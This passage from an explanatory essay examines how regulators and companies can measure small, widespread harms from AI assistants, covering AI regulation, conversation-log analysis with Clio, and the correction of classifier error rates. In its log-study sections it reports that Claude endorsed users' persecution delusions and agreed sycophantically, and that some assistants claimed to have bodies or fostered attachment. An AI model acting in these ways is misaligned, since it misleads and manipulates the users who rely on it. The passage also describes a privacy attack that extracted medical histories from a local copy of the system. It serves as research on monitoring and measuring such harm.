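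These replies defend the penalty as a punishment, but the number of violations still doesn't measure harm, because nobody estimated what New Mexicans lost. The same method would give absurd results for the kettles. If 20 million people receive a slanted recommendation and each recommendation counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $100 billion for $40 million of harm. The penalty would equal the harm only if it were $2 per violation.

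Ormerod's objection would be weaker against an AI company. New Mexico had to assume that people saw Meta's public statements, but an assistant's logs record which account received which answer. A state that obtained the logs could count slanted answers fairly accurately, and could avoid Goldman's objection by counting each user once. It still would not know how many of those users bought a different kettle as a result.

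### What AI companies have to measure or report

A regulator can test an assistant from outside, but it needs the company's help to learn what happened in private conversations. The duties to provide that help are new, and most concern either children or severe harm.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The agency can demand such information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for and monitor negative effects on children and teenagers, and how they make money from keeping users engaged. The questions set no minimum severity, so the inquiry covers minor harms spread across many young users, such as a chatbot flattering teenagers into wasting an evening. It would not cover a chatbot that sells an adult the wrong product.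 The answers go to the FTC and not to the public, and a company that has never measured small harms has little to report.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and the state will publish the data. Few other laws require companies to count how often something happens in private conversations. But this count covers only one severe risk, so it leaves out diffuse minor harm. The law also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation without proving the size of the loss, though the user must still have suffered one.

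Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers harm to groups, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a lawyer could argue that taking $40 million from 10 million people qualifies, even though a $4 loss is not significant by itself. That argument would be much harder to make about an accidental slant, because the ban targets deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5 also doesn't require companies to measure anything.

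Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. This duty has no minimum severity, so the data could reveal a small disadvantage that a recruitment tool imposes on thousands of applicants. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Most small losses do not qualify, although widespread discrimination might, even if each person lost little.

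The larger gap is that "high-risk" refers to particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so neither article covers an assistant that recommends kettles. EU negotiators also agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

A separate part of the Act covers the general-purpose models behind assistants. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code lists four risks that developers must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, defined as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, including by targeting large populations. The code would therefore cover an assistant designed to slightly influence millions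 of voters, but probably not ordinary errors or accidental flattery. Here too, developers must report only serious incidents.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering diffuse harm. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These services must assess each year whether they harm consumer protection, public debate, elections, or people's physical and mental wellbeing. The preamble suggests that they consider how many people a problem could affect, so a small loss to each of millions of people falls within the assessment. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data from these services if they need it to study these risks.

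OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the limit. In early 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it and had not designated any other stand-alone chatbot. A chatbot built into a designated service can already be covered. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding xAI's chatbot Grok to its platform.

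Courts can impose similar duties on a single company. In the child safety case, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court refused to appoint a monitor because the state's plans for one were too vague. But it ordered Meta to report twice a year on its compliance and to keep its research data library open. University review boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers qualify. The court also ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. The library mainly contains public posts, so researchers could not use it to tell whether this last order was working.

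### The call for transparency reports

While the AI Act was still a draft, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed getting the missing figures more directly, by having AI companies publish regular reports, as social media companies already did. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, they asked how many people had used chatbots for medical, legal or financial advice and how often the answers were wrong, which nobody outside the companies knew.

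For each type of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the problem and how often users encountered it. It would also describe its safeguards and how well they work. If the output broke the company's rules, the company would also report on enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the reports to cover people who use AI to harm others, people who rely too much on wrong answers, and offensive or defamatory output that nobody asked for. Most of the small losses in private conversations come from people relying too much on wrong answers.

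They considered this affordable because a company would need to check only a sample. They are right about common problems. If 1% of answers in a random sample of 10,000 are wrong, the true rate is very likely between 0.8% and 1.2%, whether the company has a million conversations or a billion. Software could pick out conversations about medicine or money, but an expert would have to judge whether the advice was correct. Covering many languages well would also cost more.

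Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist, partly because the reports could damage their reputations or be used against them in court. They hoped that secrecy would come to look worse than bad figures. If it did not, they thought governments should make the reports compulsory. Compulsory reports would need common definitions, because a company that defines "wrong" narrowly would otherwise look better than an honest competitor. The reports would also supply only prevalence, one of the four factors.

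Companies have since published parts of what the essay asked for. Microsoft has issued an annual report on responsible AI since 2024, which mostly describes its procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic describe malicious uses they have stopped and publish figures on reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. Most of this concerns people who misuse AI against others, so it reveals little about users who received bad advice. OpenAI came closest to what the essay asked for in October 2025, when it estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of severe mental distress or emotional dependence on the chatbot. It chose the categories and definitions itself, and no law required it to publish the results.

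## What companies find in their own conversation logs

Only the company that runs an assistant holds all of its conversations, so only the company can directly measure how common each harm is. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American advocacy group CDT, explained that this is a problem for governments because policymakers need this information before they can decide where to spend limited resources.

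Companies have good reasons to keep staff from reading the chats, because people confide in assistants and the messages can be upsetting. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. For research, companies use language models to read the chats instead. *Where can AI be used* (2026) compares three such studies, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each analysed about 1 million conversations and Microsoft about 200,000. All three sorted conversations by the kind of work involved, which helps to estimate exposure but doesn't show whether the answers were good.

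### How software summarises chats that nobody reads

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. A language model first reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*) and groups similar answers into clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst might see a cluster titled "compare kitchen appliances" with 4,000 conversations, but not the recommendations Claude made in them.

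In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost does not stop companies from doing this.

A summary can still identify someone if it quotes them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 invented conversations, then published cluster summaries that quoted examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained a planted string, 50 leaked at least one. This was close to a worst case because the summaries were designed to copy users' words, which Clio's instructions forbid. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, but a single leaked string can expose a person.

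Nothing leaked once Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleted text that looked like contact details. This was an easy test of the deletion filter, which searched for strings like the planted ones. The filter would miss a summary that identified someone by job, town and date. The protections also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. This affects the measurement of harm because rare problems tend to form small clusters. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of 1 million, so a minimum cluster size of 25 would hide it.

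Layered protections like Clio's can also fail against a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted in a local copy of the system. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but impractical. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the company's published clusters and failed.

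*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding random noise to the results. Any published result must be almost as likely with a particular conversation in the data as without it:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same limit applies in reverse. If ε is 0.1, including someone's chat can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, though many systems allow a tiny chance of exceeding the limit. *Urania* (2025) applies this method to chat logs, and *SHIP* (2026) describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio. Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and keyword counts, then describes the cluster using only common keywords. *CALLIOPE* (2026) has a language model propose topics from keywords that many conversations share, and it doesn't use embeddings. Google has used Urania to study what people ask its image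 generator to make, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

The noise makes little difference to counts of common behaviour. An error of 20 conversations hardly matters in a category of 10,000, but it could double a category of 20 or erase it.

### Distorted beliefs in a week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for harm as well as topics in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for three ways an assistant might weaken people's control over their own lives: distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, and taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

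A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. Belief distortion is mild, for example, if the assistant fails to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. Opus also summarised the behaviour it found, and software clustered the summaries.

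Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two types were rarer. In one cluster of severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In these conversations, Claude agreed with what the user already believed more often than it made things up, which it seldom did.

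The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations. The 8% is not directly comparable with the 0.076%, which covers only severe cases of one type.

The researchers compared the ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first screening step also lost slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

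Most individually minor harms would rate as mild at worst, so these percentages exclude them. The screening model might well have filtered out a conversation about kettles before anyone rated it.

### Potential harm and actual harm

The 0.076% is the share of conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient. Even a good doctor, who doesn't override the patient's wishes, has the potential to do so.

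The team also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted moral judgements. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages Claude had drafted to a romantic interest and then written things like "it wasn't me".

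The researchers checked moderate as well as severe conversations for signs of actual distortion, so the 0.048% comes from a larger group than the 0.076% rated severe. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 gives nearly two-thirds, but that is not the share of severe conversations that did real damage.

They believe these figures are probably too low, because someone can follow bad advice and never mention it to Claude again. That is plausible, but two other errors push the figures up. Classifiers wrongly flag some harmless conversations, which matters a great deal when true cases are this rare. Many users also arrived with a false belief and asked Claude to confirm it, so some of them would have acted on it anyway.

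To illustrate the scale, Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rate, 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. This figure is exposure times prevalence (N × p) and leaves out the other two factors. Its sampling error is only about 4,400 either way. Applying Claude's rate to another assistant is a much bigger source of error, and the researchers expect rates to differ because companies have different models and users.

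Users' ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users' moral judgements or actions had actually been distorted. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most of the people its assistant had misled, and one that trained its model to win approval might make the problem worse.

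In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after two new Claude models came out. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If better models make fewer coding mistakes, for example, fewer people will rate conversations because of them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample. But the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in the mix of topics can't explain the whole increase.

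### Users in distress on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports shares of users as well as shares of messages. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

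These figures count users in distress, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress or made it worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some of the users counted here presumably got help from ChatGPT. If it became better at supporting people in a crisis, more of them might turn to it, which would raise the percentages.

Measuring harm requires counting bad answers. One question in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is how many conversations a year involve an AI system encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts in American users who seek support.

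OpenAI also measured bad answers, but for real conversations it published only the improvement. It estimated that recent changes had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. It didn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many bad answers remain. If ChatGPT had been mishandling conversations with 2% of those 1.2 million users each week, 8,400 people a week would still get bad answers, and if the rate had been 20%, 84,000 would. On a test of difficult conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, but the company cautions that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use.

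Experts also disagree about which answers are bad. When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. This range doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI's system spots distress. OpenAI says only that the system has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

### How the wording of a question changes the result

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, which were analyzed with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups received only the combined results. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no right to block them for being embarrassing.

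The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Such work was most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Mistakes could therefore harm many users, although the finding doesn't show how often Claude made them.

Anthropic warned the researchers not to use cluster descriptions to measure how common a harm is. A model asked what Claude did wrong will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. The descriptions also exaggerate, and ordinary agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Nobody can read the original chats to check, so other errors of this kind could easily go unnoticed.

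Sharma and colleagues' main percentages avoid the worst of this problem because their classifier had a "none" option. Their finding that Claude distorts beliefs mainly by agreeing with users is less reliable because they derived it from cluster descriptions.

Rates based on only a few cases are imprecise, even when the question is clear. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke the company's election rules. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, only about five would have broken the rules, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.005%. None of the three figures would reveal a slightly slanted account of a candidate's policies.

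### What happens outside the log

Logs are most reliable for comparisons. If the classifier in the Claude study flagged too many harmless chats in every topic, the 8% for relationships would be too high, but the true rate would probably still be higher than for software. The same applies to trends if the company keeps the same classifier and the mix of users stays similar.

A log normally ends when the user closes the chat. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside these sessions, and it has added a survey. It also tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with private summaries of how they use Claude. This could show what people did with the advice, but not losses they never noticed.

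The logs also don't show what would have happened without the conversation. Someone who leaves a partner after Claude calls him "toxic" might have left anyway, and leaving might have been the right decision.

Finally, outsiders depend on what a company decides to define and publish. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, who says of the companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anthropic's programme with outside researchers partly addresses this, but it covers only one company, whose staff still run every analysis. None of the releases discussed here gives the share of shopping answers that recommended a product when an equally good one cost less. A company could measure this cheaply with a system like Clio, although the model would also need the prices on the day of each conversation.

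## Counting rare outputs with classifiers that make mistakes

A company that used a system like Clio to count slanted shopping answers would also count some answers that the classifier wrongly flagged as slanted. These errors hardly matter when a harm is common, but they can double the count of a rare one.

### How false alarms inflate a rare harm

A classifier flags the harmful conversations it finds and some harmless ones. As a share of all conversations:

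measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

In symbols, m = rp + f(1 − p). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest counts posts that break its rules, and works through a case that also applies to conversations. Suppose the true prevalence (p) is 0.1%, the recall (r) is 90% and the false positive rate (f) is 0.1%. Out of 1 million conversations, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier finds 900 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured prevalence (m) is 1,899 in a million, or about 0.19%, which is nearly double the true figure.

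Better recall wouldn't help, because if the classifier found all 1,000 harmful conversations, the measured figure would rise to 0.2%. The overestimate grows as the harm gets rarer. At a true prevalence of 0.01%, the same classifier would flag 90 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured figure would be about 11 times the true one.

Classifiers usually undercount common harms. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of 10,000 shopping answers were slanted, the classifier flagged 800 slanted answers and 90 harmless ones, giving an estimate of 8.9% instead of 10%. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true prevalence equals f / (1 − r + f), which is about 1% for the classifier in the Pinterest case. Many of the figures AI companies publish are far below 1%. A false positive rate of 0.05% would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% of Claude conversations that Anthropic's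 classifier rated as severe.

### Subtracting the false alarms

Anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, now called the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, in 1978 for medical screening tests. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, and in this example it is more than half.

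The hard part is finding out the false positive rate. People have to check a large number of harmless items and count how many the classifier flagged. With n harmless items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). To know a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, that margin must equal 0.2f, so:

n = 1.96² × (1 − f) / (0.2² × f) ≈ 96,000

The number is so large because estimating the false alarm rate this well takes about 96 false alarms, and only one in 1,000 harmless items produces one. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.12%.

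A smaller check can give absurd results. If people check only 1,000 harmless items, there is a 37% chance that they find no false alarms, and the correction then raises the estimate to 0.21%. There is a 26% chance that they find two or more, which makes the corrected prevalence negative.

Checking only the conversations that the classifier flagged takes much less work. Reading 400 of the 1,899 would show that about 47% are actually harmful, give or take 5 percentage points. Multiplying the measured 0.19% by 47% and dividing by the recall gives roughly 0.1% again. But the 47% changes whenever the true prevalence does, so people have to keep reading new conversations, and the flagged ones are probably among the most private.

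### Checking risky items more often

Random sampling also wastes effort when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains an average of one harmful conversation. *Weighted sampling* draws likely cases more often, then corrects the estimate for this.

Suppose a classifier that uses little compute marks 10,000 of 1 million conversations as risky, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Researchers then read 500 randomly chosen conversations from each group. In the marked group, they will find about 40 harmful conversations. Each had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so it represents 20 conversations, which gives an estimate of about 800 harmful conversations in that group. In the unmarked group, each conversation they read represents 1,980. About nine times in ten, the researchers find nothing harmful there and estimate a total of around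 800. The rest of the time, they usually find one harmful conversation and estimate about 2,800. The estimate is correct on average, but finding a single harmful conversation in the unmarked group can more than triple it.

Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year. Its system gives each post a weight:

weight = number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models that help enforce Pinterest's rules, and the constant lets the system draw any post with at least one view. The system draws posts in proportion to their weights, and a language model decides whether each one breaks the rules. The system then divides each result by the post's chance of selection to calculate the share of all views that went to rule-breaking posts. The risk score affects which posts the system checks, but not how the language model labels them.

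For the same number of labels, sampling by both views and a risk score finds 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts as sampling by views alone. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, an out-of-date risk score made the margin of error up to 63% wider but barely changed the average estimate. Relying too heavily on the score was worse, because a few posts with a tiny chance of selection then dominated the result. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

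An AI company could copy most of this system, but private conversations differ from posts in several ways. When a million people see one post, Pinterest labels it once and counts it a million times. An assistant's answer usually has one reader, so view counts don't help the company choose what to check, but no single popular answer can dominate the total either. Pinterest also sends a random part of its sample to human reviewers, which would be much more intrusive with a private conversation about, say, a divorce. And if the harm happens only once per person, the company has to sample users first and then look at their conversations. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar method for counting the users who saw at least one bad post, but they have not yet developed it.

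Researchers can apply the same idea to a model instead of its logs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the normal version would produce a rare harmful answer. This requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

### Two corrections and when they fail

*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction. It doesn't estimate the recall and false positive rate separately. Instead, people check a random sample of the same conversations, and researchers subtract the classifier's average error:

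estimated prevalence = measured prevalence − (share flagged in the checked sample − share truly harmful in the checked sample)

If people check 10,000 conversations in the running example, the classifier will flag about 19 of them and people will find about 10 harmful. The difference is 0.09 percentage points, and subtracting it from the classifier's flag rate of 0.19% gives an estimated harmful rate of 0.1%. A refined version of the method, PPI++, relies less on the classifier when it is inaccurate.

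Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the classifier is perfect. They also tested the methods, with language models as judges, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. For estimates of how often one model won, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

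Their simulations cover only prevalences from 10% to 90%. Applying their formulas to the 0.1% example, with 10,000 checked conversations and a very large number of classified ones, gives these approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Margin around 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.07 percentage points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±0.065 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.06 |
| PPI++ | ±0.05 |

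Only PPI++ does better than ignoring the classifier, and it still can't tell a prevalence of 0.06% from one of 0.14%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased when harm is more common in the checked set than in real use, provided the classifier's error rates are the same in both. This advantage is important because researchers often fill a checked set with harmful examples. Suppose the set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, and the classifier misses about 50 of the harmful ones and flags perhaps one harmless one. Prediction-powered inference would add about 5 percentage points to correct for the undercount, giving an estimated prevalence of about 5%, or 50 times the truth. Researchers can avoid this error by weighting the checked conversations according to their chance of selection, if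 they know it.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator avoids that bias, but 500 harmless conversations are far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the checking between harmful and harmless items, which implies checking about 50 harmless items for every harmful one in this example.

The correction fails when the error rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan-Gladen estimate placed the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The grader was barely better than chance on the first model's answers but clearly better on the second's, so no single set of error rates could fit both.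 The uncorrected grades already placed the first model about 13 points behind, and dividing by r − f magnified that false gap. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly placed the first model ahead but overestimated its lead by a factor of about three.

An AI company would risk the same mistake if it measured its classifier's error rates on last year's assistant and used them to correct this year's figures. When human labels are scarce, researchers can instead set limits on how bad the classifier might be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that this makes estimates more precise but adds a small bias.

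### A quality check that reported no failures

Low recall is a bigger problem when a harm is common or a classifier seldom flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model checked the quality of test conversations, and people then read the transcripts. The automatic check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found in one batch, and about 18% across all batches. In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, although people confirmed 23 defects, such as mistakes in confirming an order.

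The language model had detected many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about trouble with the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But its form had categories only for understanding the customer, matching the brand's tone and personalising the service, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under tone. The pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on these scores. Likewise, if the form used by a classifier for AI assistants has no category for slanted recommendations, the classifier might record a recommendation for an overpriced kettle under "unhelpful tone" or not at all.

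When the measured prevalence is zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives −f / (r − f), where f is the false-positive rate and r is the recall. This is zero or negative however many defects people find. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from a check that never flags anything. This is right for their agent, because the check's recall may have been zero. If researchers know that the recall is high, a result of zero still sets an upper limit on the true prevalence. For example, if a check with 90% recall flags none of 10,000 conversations, the true prevalence is very likely below about 0.03%.

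The 18% figure is only a rough guide to other systems. It counts types of problem rather than individual bad answers, and a program generated the test conversations, with extra emphasis on difficult orders. Human readers miss things too. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, one found 15 defective and the other found nine, and they agreed on eight of the defective ones.

### Detecting risky behaviour instead of harm

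Some harms build up over many conversations and depend on the user, so no classifier could find them in a single answer. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft look instead for eight kinds of behaviour that might lead to psychological harm. In four of them, the assistant claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life history. In the other four, it encourages the user to become attached to it, presents itself as a replacement for other people, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps invade someone's privacy.

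The team generated 47,062 artificial answers and had language models label them. Their best detector uses a low-compute classifier to pick out suspicious answers and a language model to confirm them. On answers that a person had labelled, it averaged 76% recall and 86% *precision* (the share of flagged answers that show the behaviour).

Akpinar and colleagues then ran the detector on real conversations. It flagged 1.5% of answers in a sample from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models, and 14.9% in a collection from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. They warn that these flag rates are not estimates of prevalence. People checked some of the flagged answers but no representative sample of the rest, so nobody knows how many cases the detector missed. The results also depend heavily on the method. On the same WildChat answers, its classifier alone flagged 3.2%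 and its language model alone flagged 0.4%. The last figure is odd, because the language model has to confirm everything the combined detector flags, so it should flag at least 1.5% on its own.

The 86% precision doesn't carry over to ordinary use either. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a test show a behaviour. A recall of 76% and a precision of 86% then imply a false positive rate of about 1.4%. If only one answer in 1,000 shows the behaviour in ordinary use, the same detector's precision falls to about 5%. The low flag rates on WildChat suggest that the real false positive rate was lower than 1.4%, but nobody has measured it.

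Even a perfect count would not measure harm, because the same affectionate sentence might help one user and deepen another's dependence. The flags also clustered in the delusion chats, where after one answer encouraged attachment, the next was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. A hundred flagged answers could therefore come from only a few people.

Akpinar and colleagues recommend testing detectors on artificial and public conversations, so that companies don't routinely need people to read users' private chats. This protects users but makes the corrections less reliable, because a detector's error rates may differ in the conversations nobody reads.

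### Margins of error and false trends

In the running example, a company that classified 1 million conversations could report a prevalence of 0.19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.181% to 0.199%. The true prevalence, 0.1%, is far outside that interval. The interval accounts only for *sampling error*, the chance that a different million conversations would have given a different result.

Lee and colleagues give a formula that also includes uncertainty about the classifier. If people check h harmful and k harmless conversations, and the classifier labels n others, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

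[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/k + p² × r(1 − r)/h] / (r − f)²

With n = 1 million, k = 10,000 and h = 200, the middle term accounts for about 98% of the variance. The correct margin of error is about ±0.07 percentage points, roughly eight times what the company reported. Checking more harmless conversations would narrow it, but classifying another million conversations would hardly help.

This formula still assumes one fixed classifier. A different language model or a reworded instruction might give a different answer, and more data doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Messing (2026) tested this on Chatbot Arena in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treating the average across three models and five wordings as the correct answer. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals from a single model and wording contained that answer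 only 78% of the time. With more data, they contained it even less often because they narrowed around the wrong value. Messing recommends averaging over several models and wordings, which reduces the effect of disagreement between classifiers but can't remove an error they all share. Fiedler asks researchers to state which kinds of randomness an interval includes.

Changing the classifier can also make prevalence appear to change when it hasn't. If an update raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15% while true prevalence stayed at 0.1%, measured prevalence would rise from 0.19% to 0.24%, an increase of 26%. At Pinterest, the recall of different language models on one policy ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above, so replacing one model with another could easily create a false trend.

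Redefining the harm has the same effect. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their language model on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, it flagged 26.7% of answers for claiming to have a physical body. More than three-quarters of these narrated actions between asterisks, as people do in role-play. A company that stopped counting such answers could report a fall from 27% to about 6% without changing its chatbot.

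Pinterest records each version of its policies and instructions and periodically relabels older posts under the new ones to keep its figures comparable. An AI company can relabel only the conversations it has kept, and it may have promised users that it would delete them.

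## Test questions, donated chats and volunteer panels

Researchers outside an AI company have no stored conversations to relabel, so they put test questions to the assistant or find users who will share their chats. Both methods produce a rate of bad answers, but multiplying that rate by the number of users may not give a reliable estimate of total harm.

### The error count for Google's AI Overviews

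AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above many of its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check how often they are right, and published the results in April 2026. According to the Miami Herald's reprint, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the article estimated that the overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

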